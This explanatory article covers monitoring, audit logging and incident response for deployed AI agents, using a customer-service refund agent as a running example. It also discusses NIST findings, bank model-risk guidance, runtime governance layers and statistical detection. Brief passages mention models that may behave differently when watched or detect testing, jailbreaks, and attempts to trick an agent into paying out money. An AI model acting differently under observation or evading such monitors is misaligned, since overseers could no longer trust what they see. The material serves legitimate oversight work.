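# Telemetry, Audit Logs and Incident Response in the Governance of AI Systems

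## What do telemetry, audit logs and incident response do?

Telemetry is data that a running computer system sends out about its own behaviour. An audit log is a record that an organisation keeps so that someone else can later establish what the system did, for whom and under what authority. Incident response is the work of noticing a failure, stopping its effects and finding out why it happened. Engineers developed all three for ordinary software well before modern AI, and organisations now apply them to AI systems, including agents, which choose and carry out actions through software tools.

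AI systems need monitoring after release even when they have been tested beforehand. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, whereas an AI system in use meets situations that no tester tried and may answer the same input differently on two occasions. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. People across the field agreed that someone should monitor AI systems in use, but who should do it, and how, remained unresolved.

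### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop puts an agent in charge of customer service. The agent can read orders and issue refunds. The shop rents the AI model behind the agent from an AI company, which runs the model on its own machines. The AI company is the provider, and the shop, which puts the model to use, is the deployer. The shop's own program runs on a cloud host's servers, and a payment company moves the money.

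A customer asks a shop for her £40 back because the kettle she bought four months ago is too small. When her message arrives, the shop's program can record the time, her account and an identifier for the conversation, which it will attach to every later record in that conversation.

The program then assembles the prompt, which is the text the model acts on. The prompt contains the shop's standing instructions (including the returns policy), the customer's message and a description of each tool the agent may use. The shop can store all of this, along with which version of the agent was running. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose conventions let software from different companies label telemetry in the same way. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* include fields for an agent's name, identifier and version.

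The program then sends the prompt to the provider. The model first replies with a tool call, which is a request to another program, here the order database. The model cannot run the lookup itself, so the shop's program runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model replies with a request to refund £40 on the order. For each call to the model, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* provide for recording the model the shop requested and the model that replied (the names can differ), the settings, the amount of text in and out, the reason the model stopped writing, and the type of any error.

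The shop can record the tool's name, an identifier for the call, the arguments (order number, £40) and the result. The payment company makes its own entry, with a transaction number. The program passes the result back to the model, which writes a last message telling the customer that her money is on its way.

A shop may not record everything it can. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, software should leave out the instructions, the messages, the model's replies, and the arguments and results of tool calls unless the operator opts in. This is sensible because the material often contains personal data and takes up a lot of storage. But if a shop accepts the defaults, its telemetry will show that its agent called the refund tool at 11:03 and that the call raised no error, without showing the amount or the customer's reason. For live systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, OpenTelemetry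 recommends storing the content elsewhere under stricter access and keeping only a reference to it in the telemetry.

### The parts and the questions they answer

OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* sets out three forms of telemetry: metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number that sums up a period, such as refunds per hour or the share of tool calls that fail. A log is a time-stamped message about a single event. A trace is the linked record of every step in handling one request, and each step is called a span. The kettle refund makes one trace. Its outermost span runs from the customer's message to the final reply and contains five more: three calls to the model, one order lookup and one refund. A metric could show the shop that refunds had doubled this month, but someone would need the trace to see how this particular refund came about.

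Nobody reads all of this as it arrives, so engineers set monitors, which are automatic checks on telemetry that raise an alert when some condition holds. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines an alert as a notification intended for a human to read. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) includes a real monitor from Microsoft that opens a high-severity incident if a service's failure rate exceeds 4% over the past 60 minutes. A lower threshold would catch smaller problems but also cause more false alarms, meaning alerts when nothing was wrong. False alarms waste time, and Google warns that engineers who receive too many alerts start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. Other monitors check for drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour compared with a reference period, such as a gradual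 rise in the average refund between March and June.

Telemetry and monitors track what is happening. To establish who did it, an organisation needs identity controls, which tie each action to an identity and limit what that identity may do. The shop might give its agent its own login at the payment company, with a limit of £100 per refund. If the agent and all the staff shared one login, the payment company's entry for the kettle would show only that somebody at the shop had approved it.

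Proving it afterwards depends on the audit log. NIST's glossary entry for *audit log* includes the definition "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". Its entry for *audit trail* is more demanding, requiring a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from inception to result. For the kettle, the record would need to include the customer's words, the order data that the agent read, the wording of the policy on that day, the refund and the login that authorised it. Engineers can reasonably keep a sample of their traces and delete the rest after a few weeks, but an audit log with such gaps would be of little use in a dispute. A log that the shop could quietly edit would also be of little use, so some audit logs are tamper-evident, meaning that a later reader can detect any alteration.

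Resilience testing introduces faults on purpose to check, before a real failure, whether the system and its monitors can cope and whether the system recovers. The shop's engineers might block the payment tool for ten minutes on a quiet morning. They would then check whether an alert reached anyone, and whether the agent paid each waiting refund once or twice after the tool came back.

### The stages of an incident

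An incident is an event in which a system causes or threatens harm, or fails badly enough to need a response. This definition is deliberately wider than the one in computer security. NIST's guide to the subject, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), uses a legal definition that centres on threats to information and information systems "without lawful authority" and on breaches of law or of security and acceptable-use policies. If a shop's agent pays out money by mistake using its own valid login, the shop loses money, but the event fits that legal definition poorly.

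Chen and colleagues describe four stages in handling an incident: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. A review normally follows. Suppose the secret key the agent uses to log in to the payment company expires at 14:00, and every refund then fails. This example is realistic, since expired keys are among the errors in the Microsoft alert. If refunds make up a steady tenth of the agent's tool calls, and the shop has copied Microsoft's rule, failures will pass 4% of the last hour's calls at 14:24, and the monitor will raise an alert. This alert completes the detection stage, though a complaint from an annoyed customer could also have done so.

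Triage assigns the incident to a team. This can be difficult because the fault could lie with the agent, the payment connection, the cloud host or the model provider. In Microsoft's records of generative AI incidents from June 2020 to February 2024, teams had to reassign 9.3% of the incidents that a monitor detected and 14.3% of those that people reported. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the monitor's ticket, which includes the name of the failing service in its title.

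Diagnosis is the search for the cause, through logs and configuration settings. Here an engineer soon finds a log entry about an expired key. Mitigation stops the effects. At 14:50 an engineer installs a new key, and refunds go through again. Mitigation does not have to fix the cause. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues examined in detail, code bugs caused 21.5%, but engineers mitigated only 7.6% by changing code. It is often quicker to go back to the previous version and look for the bug later.

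The review produces a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. For the expired key, the change might be a monitor that gives a week's warning. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, a chapter by a Microsoft manager about the company's Azure cloud, describes the practice of listing every such change and tracking it until someone completes it. Some Azure services kept their lists in good order but did not become more reliable, because their reviews had not been thorough enough to identify the necessary repairs. The review sometimes starts before the incident is over. Recovery from a security incident now often takes weeks or months, and Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to share lessons as soon as they find them.

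Two measurements recur in this field. Time to detect is how long a failure runs before anyone notices it, which is 24 minutes in the example. The Azure team measures it from when customers first feel the effect, even if no monitor picked it up. Time to mitigate is how long the effects then take to stop, which is 26 minutes here. Some teams define it differently. The Azure chapter measures time to mitigate from the start of the impact, so it includes detection and would be 50 minutes in the example. Anyone comparing two companies' figures has to check when each measurement starts. *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report by Davidovič, also uses simulation and statistical analysis to argue that mean times to recovery or mitigation are a poor basis for decisions or for judging trends.

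### Who holds which records

The records of the kettle refund are kept in several places. They would typically be divided as follows, though the details depend on contracts and settings.

| Party | Records it is likely to hold | What it probably cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The shop (deployer) | Prompt and policy text, tool calls and results, agent version, if it has chosen to keep them | What happened inside the provider's service |
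| The model provider | Requests and replies, the exact model that answered, errors and load on its machines | Whether the refund went through, or was right |
| The cloud host | Server health, network traffic, logins to the shop's hosting account | What the traffic meant |
| The payment company | Amount, time, transaction number, the login that made the request | Why the agent paid |
| The customer | Her own messages, the replies, her bank statement | Nearly everything else |

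Rao and colleagues found this complaint repeatedly in the literature. One paper they cite observes that developers, hosts and providers each "have only partial information", and another that a model's developer does not know how people are using it unless a deployer monitors that use or passes on customers' reports. Pooling the records is difficult because activity logs may contain personal data that the holder cannot legally share without consent, and a provider may have promised its business customers not to share them at all. So if the shop suspects that a change by the provider made its agent behave differently, it can check the model name in its own telemetry, but it has to ask the provider for anything more.

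### A refund that passes every check

The shop should not have refunded the kettle, which worked and which the customer had owned for four months. The shop's policy gives customers 30 days to return unused goods if they change their minds, and a year to claim a refund on faulty goods. The agent has misread the policy and applies the one-year limit to both.

Google recommends that a team able to monitor only four things about a service choose latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how full the system is). None of these would reveal the agent's incorrect refund. The agent answered in seconds, traffic was normal, the servers had plenty of room, and the payment company returned a success code, so the monitor recorded no failed calls. A check for drift would also miss the mistake if the agent has read the policy this way since its first day, because there is no earlier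 period of correct refunds to compare with. The customer is unlikely to complain, since she received the £40.

This is a silent failure, in which every automatic indicator still shows the system as healthy. Ordinary software has silent failures too. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop whose website is up 100% of the time but does not always put the black shoes in the basket when a customer clicks on them. In Rao and colleagues' terms, the shop has operational monitoring, which covers whether the service keeps running, but lacks functionality monitoring, which covers whether it still works as intended. Chen and colleagues categorize the AI version as "invalid inference", in which the service returns a bad result without any error. They place 14.5% of Microsoft's severe generative AI incidents in this category, including malfunctioning content filters.

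If the shop opted in to recording content, the trace of the refund contains the delivery date, the customer's reason and the text of the policy, which are all a person would need to spot the mistake. But no monitor compares them. A bookkeeper may be the first to notice, at the end of the quarter, that the shop has refunded many working kettles.

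## How does governing a running AI system differ from governing ordinary software?

The shop's monitors missed the kettle refund because they checked whether the software was running properly, and it was. Engineers developed such monitors for programs whose behaviour someone had specified in advance.

Suppose the shop handled refunds with an ordinary program. The returns policy would be a few lines of code that refuse a refund if the customer has changed her mind and more than 30 days have passed. Engineers would keep every version of the code, so they could tell what was running on any given day. Before each release, they would test the program on cases with known right answers, such as a customer trying to return a working kettle after four months. A second engineer would approve each change. Each employee and program would have access only to what the role required, and an engineer on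 call would deal with alerts at night.

According to Rao and colleagues, software developers were by 2008 settling on DevOps, which automates much of the testing and monitoring of software across its life. MLOps later did something similar for machine learning. Rao and colleagues think these methods supply only a small part of the measurement that advanced AI systems need. AI agents undermine several of the assumptions behind these methods, some more than others.

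### No right answer at run time

A test checks a system's output against a right answer that someone wrote down beforehand. The shop can test its agent this way by writing 200 sample conversations and marking the correct decision for each, but real customers will write things the samples don't cover. If a customer complains that her kettle "never really suited us", nobody has recorded whether that counts as a fault or a change of mind, so the shop has nothing to check the agent's decision against. An ordinary program would make her choose a reason from a menu, and engineers could test every option.

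Engineers call verified right answers ground truth. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who describe ground truth after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". The shop could pay someone to review a sample of refunds, but human review is slow and expensive. It could also have a second AI model judge every refund, but that model wouldn't have verified answers either.

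### A failure may not happen twice

When an ordinary program makes a mistake, an engineer can usually reproduce it with the same input, change the code and confirm that the mistake is gone. Some bugs are harder to reproduce, such as those that depend on the exact timing of two programs. This difficulty is normal with AI models, because the same prompt can produce different replies.

Suppose the agent wrongly grants a particular refund request 2% of the time. If an engineer replays the logged conversation 50 times, and the runs are independent, she has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing the mistake. She needs 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If she then rewrites the agent's instructions, another 149 runs without a mistake would be good evidence only that the rate had fallen below 2%. One attendee at a NIST workshop complained that people ignore this kind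 of uncertainty when they record monitoring results.

Engineers can often get by with sparse logs for an ordinary program because they can rerun it to recover missing details. But if the shop did not record what its agent read and wrote, rerunning the agent may produce a different conversation.

### The provider can change the model

Change approval relies on the organisation that runs the software also making the changes. The shop rents its model, so its refund decisions could shift even when nobody at the shop had changed anything, and its change records would not show why.

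Ordinary software also depends on outside companies. A shop's payment company, for example, may update its programs without asking the shop. But the company publishes the format of each request and reply, and a change that breaks the format will usually cause errors that a monitor can count. A model that has become worse at reading a returns policy still replies in fluent English and makes tool calls in the correct format, so a monitor that counts errors may not detect the change.

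Methods from ordinary software still help. The shop can ask for a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and it can rerun its sample conversations every night to look for changes. Going back to the previous version is harder if the provider has withdrawn it. Attendees at the NIST workshops also said it was difficult to keep up with vendors' rapid releases. Before each new feature came into use, they wanted to be sure that they could monitor it and that it complied with their policies.

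### The agent chooses its own actions

An engineer can read the code of an ordinary service and list every call it may make to another program. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (Oswal and Cadeddu, 2026) points out that this is impossible for an agent, because the model selects each call and composes its details while it runs. An agent is also an unusual account holder because it may exist for only one task.

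Role-based access control is therefore too coarse. A rule that lets the agent reach the payment company does not specify which payments it may make. Oswal and Cadeddu note that whether a payment should be allowed usually depends on details inside the request, such as the amount and the recipient, which ordinary network controls do not examine.

How much an agent's unpredictability matters depends on its tools. The shop's engineers know that their agent can only look up orders and issue refunds, and the payment company caps each refund at £100. They cannot list in advance when it will do either, but they can limit the damage from any single mistake. If they gave the same agent a web browser and a command line, they could no longer say much in advance about what it might do.

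On-call staff also have a harder job. When an ordinary service fails, the engineer on duty can expect an error message and a set of instructions. Attendees at the NIST workshops said it was unclear what an organisation should do once it detects an anomaly in an AI system, and asked who would have the power to act on it.

### What practitioners told NIST

These complaints come from a wider collection that Rao and colleagues drew from 87 papers and three workshops. They started with 23 of the papers, found the rest mainly through citations and attendees' suggestions, and included none later than June 2025. They held the workshops in April and May 2025, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. (These add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) The participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than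 ten federal agencies. Two reviewers then sorted the attendees' statements and excerpts from the papers into six kinds of monitoring.

| Kind of monitoring | Question | Examples of the difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Ground truth is missing, and drift is hard to detect |
| Operational | Does it provide a consistent service? | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
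| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Researchers know little about how users and systems influence each other |
| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when someone is monitoring it |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single case |

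A larger share of the workshop discussions than of the literature concerned human factors, and a smaller share concerned security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors.

Other difficulties affect all six kinds. Methods and tools lack trusted standards, and attendees often did not know what to measure. Employees may use AI services through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and one attendee thought customers would have to ask for monitoring before anyone had a reason to build it. Monitoring also costs money and needs experts who are hard to hire. Basic questions were still open, including how often to monitor ("Does continuous really mean continuous?") and how monitoring differs from an audit.

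These findings are expert opinions. Rao and colleagues did not measure how many failures any monitor detects, and the number of experts who mention a problem is a poor guide to how much damage it does. Several of the problems, including scattered logs, personal data in records and a shortage of skilled staff, are also common at large websites and are older than generative AI. The lack of ground truth, the variability of results and the worry about deception have more to do with AI itself. Rao and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect when someone is testing them, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in real use.

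### How banks govern models

Banks have long relied on calculations whose accuracy they could not check when they used them. For example, a bank may use a model to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and it learns only later whether the estimate was any good. In 2011 two US supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on managing this "model risk". A third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

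The three agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. It describes an inventory of the models a bank is using or developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each. Validation usually comes before a model's first use. It includes examining the model's design and assumptions, and outcomes analysis, which compares the model's results with what happened. Monitoring then continues as customers, products and markets change.

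Suppose a model predicts that 3% of 10,000 borrowers will default within two years. The bank may have to wait the full two years to check the prediction, but if 500 borrowers default instead of 300, it has a reason to adjust the model or build a new one. After the kettle refund, no later event shows the shop that the customer should not have received her £40.

The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to be objective and enough standing to bring about change. The agencies now judge validation by the rigour of the review and give less weight to the reviewers' position in the organisation. The consultancy Management Solutions' summary, *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, describes the revision as less prescriptive than the 2011 version but built on the same foundations.

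The agencies also consider it sound practice to validate models bought from vendors and compare their results with real outcomes, even when the vendor keeps its code, data or methods secret. So banks have some experience of relying on models they cannot inspect. They have less experience with models that act, as the shop's agent does when it issues a refund. A credit model produces a number, which a person or a fixed rule then uses.

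### What US bank supervisors now expect

The 2026 guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. The agencies explain in a footnote that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls through its existing risk management. The guidance is voluntary. The OCC's notice to banks, *Model Risk Management* (2026), states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. The notice also states that the guidance is most relevant to banks with assets above $30 billion. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the older documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

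The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* disputes some commentators' view that the exclusion was a sign of regulators stepping back. It argues that the technology was moving too fast for any fixed framework and that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply.

More specific guidance followed in the autumn. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September. The OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is a new official name for AI, after a recent executive order, and does not imply that a system is more intelligent than people.

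The OCC (2026) tells examiners to consider what AI adds to existing categories of risk, such as credit and operational risk, rather than treat it as a separate category. It also suggests classifying a use of AI by what could go wrong and how much authority the system has. By this standard, a simple rule-based program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

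The OCC's framework takes account of most of the differences described above. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may borrow principles from model risk management but adapt them to systems that give variable results, change quickly or rely on models that a third party keeps updating. They may also document an agent's intended and excluded uses, the data it can reach and the actions it could take. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. These measures are optional, since the framework creates no new enforceable requirements for banks.

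### Do agents need a new architecture?

The OCC's approach extends the controls banks already have. Some engineers believe agents need a new layer of software that would check each action before it takes effect.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives five reasons why existing permission systems fall short:

- They judge one request at a time, but an agent's plan may be harmful only as a whole.
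- They look at a single requester, although a person may have instructed one agent, which then instructed another.
- They have no built-in way to give the second agent the first one's permissions minus a few.
- They do not remember earlier requests. An agent that has just read a confidential file perhaps should not send an email outside the company, even if it may do so on other days.
- They answer only yes or no, when the right response might be to reduce a payment, ask a person or undo something.

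Tallam proposes a central component that evaluates the whole plan and chain of delegation, then has the organisation's existing network, identity, device and data controls enforce its decision. Oswal and Cadeddu's design also intercepts an agent's actions before they are carried out. It refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt so that a person can decide whether to define the action. If the shop's agent tried to offer store credit, for instance, the system would block the offer and the shop would learn that its agent had tried to make one. The system keeps one entry for each type of refused action, because an agent may retry many times after a refusal and logging every attempt could fill the database.

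Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge three drawbacks of such a layer: every action has to wait for a decision, each agent needs a helper program beside it, and the agents have to stop work when the governing system breaks down.

The evidence that it works is still thin. Tallam built the core of the decision component and found that it limited delegated permissions correctly in every trial and decided in a few millionths of a second. These results show that the component follows its own rules quickly, but Tallam leaves testing the full system on a live agent benchmark to later work. Oswal and Cadeddu, who work for the company building their system, write that their paper is "not an evaluation". Four of the system's five parts are running in private pilots, and the fifth is not yet connected.

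Existing controls also have supporters. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. Many failures of AI services are also ordinary. The Microsoft records that Chen and colleagues studied include code bugs, which operations teams have dealt with for decades. Even Tallam says the new architecture rests on old principles, such as giving each user the least access necessary, and expects existing permission software to do part of the work. But these supporters have not shown by experiment that familiar controls are enough for agents. Harker and the OCC write about bank supervision, so they leave most of Tallam's technical objections unanswered.

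The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. For an agent with two tools and a £100 limit, ordinary access control already provides most of what a new layer would add. Tallam's argument is much stronger for agents that take long sequences of actions or pass tasks to one another, because a series of permissible steps can produce an impermissible result.

Neither approach automatically catches the kettle refund, because the agent had permission to issue refunds, the amount was under the limit, and the agent acted alone. Tallam says explicitly that the architecture governs what an agent may do and does not correct the model's reasoning. The simplest remedy is an ordinary line of code in the refund tool that sends refund requests for orders older than 30 days to a member of staff. It would have stopped this refund, but the shop would have to pay someone to read every late claim, including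 the genuine ones.

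## What is measured, and when does it raise an alarm?

A monitor can only check what the telemetry contains. If the shop follows OpenTelemetry's conventions and leaves the default settings alone, its record of the kettle refund will look roughly like this (the names and numbers are invented):

```
invoke_agent refund-helper       9.0 s   version 14, conversation conv_81c
├─ chat model-a                  2.1 s   tokens in 1,850, out 38
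├─ execute_tool look_up_order    0.2 s   call id call_01
├─ chat model-a                  2.6 s   tokens in 1,960, out 45
├─ execute_tool issue_refund     1.1 s   call id call_02
└─ chat model-a                  2.9 s   tokens in 2,040, out 90
```

Each line is a span, and the five inside `invoke_agent` run one after another. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The input count rises with each call because the shop's program resends the whole conversation each time. In the full record, every value has a fixed field name. OpenTelemetry uses `gen_ai.request.model` for the model the shop asked for, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the number of input tokens and `gen_ai.tool.name` for the tool.

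No span here has an error field, because the conventions require `error.type` only when an operation fails. If the payment company had not replied, the `issue_refund` span would have included an `error.type` value such as `timeout`. Tools often run inside the shop's own program, where automatic recording may miss them and create no span, so OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add those spans by hand.

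The customer's message, the returns policy and the £40 are missing because the conventions leave content out by default. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, describes an optional event that can carry the chat history separately from the trace, though OpenTelemetry does not yet support such events in every programming language. Even with all the content switched on, the spans would not include the model's private reasoning, so an engineer could read the policy and the refund but would have to guess how the model got from one to the other.

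### Conventions that are still changing

These field names are provisional, except for the error field, which comes from OpenTelemetry's general conventions and is already stable. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) explains that in June the project moved every generative AI field into a separate repository, so that the group in charge could revise them without waiting for the general release cycle. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* is the notice left on the old page. The new repository labels the fields "Development". Wang, whose employer sells software that exports this kind of telemetry, notes that the repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026. In May, Greptime (2026), another vendor, found no public timetable for a stable version, but thought the core concepts had settled and that building on them was "a reasonable bet".

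Libraries also differ in the telemetry they produce. OpenTelemetry tells older libraries to keep sending their existing format unless the operator switches to the new one, so at least two formats are in use. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), written by a Datadog engineer, compares more than a dozen libraries and frameworks. Some replaced the standard names with their own. One used the right names but sent every value as text, so a receiving system would have to convert numbers before adding them up. Another attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each its own, so a monitor that counted `issue_refund` spans from that library would find none.

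Groves warns that mismatched names make a dashboard show zeros without causing an error. The ranking of the libraries is one engineer's opinion, and Datadog sells monitoring, but anyone can check the individual faults in the raw records, as Groves recommends. OpenTelemetry's Weaver tool compares the fields a program sends with the official list.

### Thresholds for service health

The simplest check compares a number with a limit, as Microsoft's 4% rule does. A percentage can mislead when it is based on few requests. Suppose 1% of the shop's tool calls fail on an ordinary day, for reasons such as slow networks. If the agent makes 20 tool calls an hour, a single failure is 5% and breaks the limit. The chance of at least one failure in an hour is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%, so an hourly check would raise about four false alarms a day. At 1,000 calls an hour, about 10 would normally fail, and it would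 take more than 40 failures to break the limit, which almost never happens by chance.

The small shop could require at least five failures in the hour as well. That would end the false alarms, but the monitor would also miss some real incidents. If refunds are a tenth of the agent's calls, the shop makes two an hour, so an expired payment key would never produce five failures in one hour. The refund tool needs its own rule, such as an alert after three failures in a row.

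Generative AI also adds new quantities to watch. Wang lists metrics for token use, the duration of each operation and the time until the first piece of a reply arrives. Token counts can reveal faults that error counts miss. If an agent stuck in a loop calls the model 60 times and every call succeeds, the error rate stays at zero while the bill grows. The kettle refund used 5,850 input tokens, so ordinary conversations should stay well below an alert threshold of 50,000 per conversation.

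A limit on failures can't trigger an alert if the telemetry stops arriving. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can cover this case with an alert for too little activity, such as no refunds between noon and two on a weekday.

Setting any of these limits requires knowing what is normal. Rao and colleagues report that attendees at the NIST workshops wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, but also asked whether anyone had established the baselines for measuring deviation.

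Even well-chosen limits reveal little about what the measured activity means. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, a description of their own company's governance platform, argue that when computing use jumps, general monitoring tools cannot distinguish a normal data fetch from a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. In the kettle example, computing use did not jump at all.

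### Drift statistics

A drift statistic compares two whole distributions, so it can detect changes that don't affect the average or the error rate. A common one is the population stability index, which lenders have long used to check whether new borrowers resemble those whose data they used to build a credit model. An analyst sorts the values into bins and calculates the share in each bin for a reference period (e, for expected) and for the current period (a, for actual). The index is the sum of (a − e) ln(a/e) over the bins.

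Suppose the shop compares the sizes of its refunds in March and June:

| Refund | March share (e) | June share (a) | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| £20 to £50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over £50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The index is 0.063. When a bin's share falls, the difference and the logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive and can't cancel the contribution of a bin whose share rose. By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little change and an index above 0.25 means a large change. If the shares had gone to 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the shift would have been twice as big and the index would have been 0.24, nearly four times as high.

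The rule of thumb does not adjust for sample size. When nothing has changed and the reference period contains many observations, random variation alone gives an average index of about (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of current observations). With ten bins and 50 refunds, that is 0.18, which the shop might mistake for a moderate shift. With 5,000 refunds, it is 0.002. The logarithm is undefined when a bin is empty, so analysts usually merge empty bins with their neighbours.

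The shop first has to turn customers' messages into something it can count, such as their length or a topic label. If it has kept the default settings, it has no messages and can only look for drift in token counts, durations and the mix of tools.

A high index shows that something changed, but the change may be harmless. For example, people buy more expensive presents in December and return some of them in January. A low index does not rule out a fault. Suppose the agent began to grant late returns of working goods and refuse late returns of broken ones, in equal numbers and at similar prices. The shares by amount and by age of order would not change. The index would stay low because it measures one variable at a time, and this fault shows only when two are combined.

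Interventions also make it harder to choose a reference period. One workshop attendee raised this with Rao and colleagues, asking how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring. If the shop corrects its agent in July, its refunds should change, and March is no longer the right comparison.

### Grading a sample

To find out whether a particular refund was right, someone has to read the content behind it, which the shop must first opt in to recording. Staff can then read a random sample each week and mark each decision against the policy.

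A larger sample is more likely to include a faulty decision. If 0.5% of decisions are faulty, a sample of 100 contains at least one faulty decision with probability 1 − 0.995^100, which is 39%. In most weeks the reader would see 100 correct refunds and might conclude that the agent was working correctly. A sample of 600 raises the probability to 95%, but reading 600 refunds at three minutes each takes 30 hours.

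This assumes that the reader notices every fault. If she catches four in five, she finds faults in only 0.4% of refunds and needs to read about 750 for the same 95%.

Choosing which refunds to check helps much more than reading faster. Suppose only 5% of refunds are for orders older than 30 days, and all the faulty decisions are among them. One in ten of those late refunds is then faulty, and a sample of 29 has a 95% chance of including a faulty one. But the shop must already suspect late refunds to know to sample them, and a sample drawn only from them would never reveal that the agent was also refunding the wrong customer.

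Customers could do some of the grading for free, but those who respond are a biased sample. Rao and colleagues quote an attendee who expected people to ignore automatic surveys or answer only when unhappy.

### Using a model as the grader

A second AI model can read far more conversations than the staff can. The shop's program sends it the conversation, the policy and a set of questions, and the model returns a verdict, usually with an explanation. OpenTelemetry has a standard event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, that can carry both. OpenTelemetry only records the result, as Wang points out, so the shop has to supply the model and check whether its verdicts are accurate.

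A grader's rate of agreement with people who grade the same cases can be very misleading when faults are rare. Suppose staff read 200 refunds and find 10 wrong. A grader that approves everything agrees with them on the other 190, or 95%. A second grader flags 8 of the 10 wrong refunds and 12 of the good ones, so it agrees with staff on 186, or 93%. The second grader has a lower agreement rate but is clearly more useful, because it catches most of the wrong refunds.

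Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Staff call 95% of refunds correct and the second grader calls 90% correct, so two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. The second grader's kappa is (0.93 − 0.86) ÷ (1 − 0.86) = 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The useless grader scores 0. Kappa is still a summary, and the shop would learn more from the share of wrong refunds the grader catches (80%) and the share of good ones it flags (6%).

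An agreement rate published for a different task can't replace this test, because the rate depends on how many faults the test cases contain, how clear the rules are and how often people agree with one another.

Model graders may also share the agent's mistakes. If the returns policy is badly worded, a grader that reads the same policy may also apply the one-year limit to a working kettle, especially if both roles use the same model. Staff would miss this mistake if they checked only the refunds that the grader flagged, so they need to read some that it approved too. Attendees at the NIST workshops also asked how to combine human labels with a model's judgements.

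### Rare events and false alarms

Running a model grader on everything and raising an alert at each flag works badly if the thing it looks for is rare. An organization may still want to do this because the grader is inexpensive to run.

Suppose a larger retailer handles a million requests, and 100 of them are attempts to trick the agent into paying out money. Its detector catches 95% of these attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 requests. It would therefore raise 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94% of its alerts would be correct. At three minutes per alert, staff would spend about 500 hours reading all 10,094 to find the 95 attempts.

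A higher catch rate would barely help, because even a detector that found all 100 would be right in only 1% of its alerts. The false alarms have to come down. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one good request in 10,500.

The retailer could instead pass the 10,094 alerts to a second detector with the same error rates. If the two detectors' mistakes are independent, about 90 real attempts and 100 false alarms remain, which staff can read in a morning or two. That is a strong assumption, because both detectors may flag a polite customer who quotes the refund rules at length, and two detectors built on the same model are likely to be wrong about many of the same requests.

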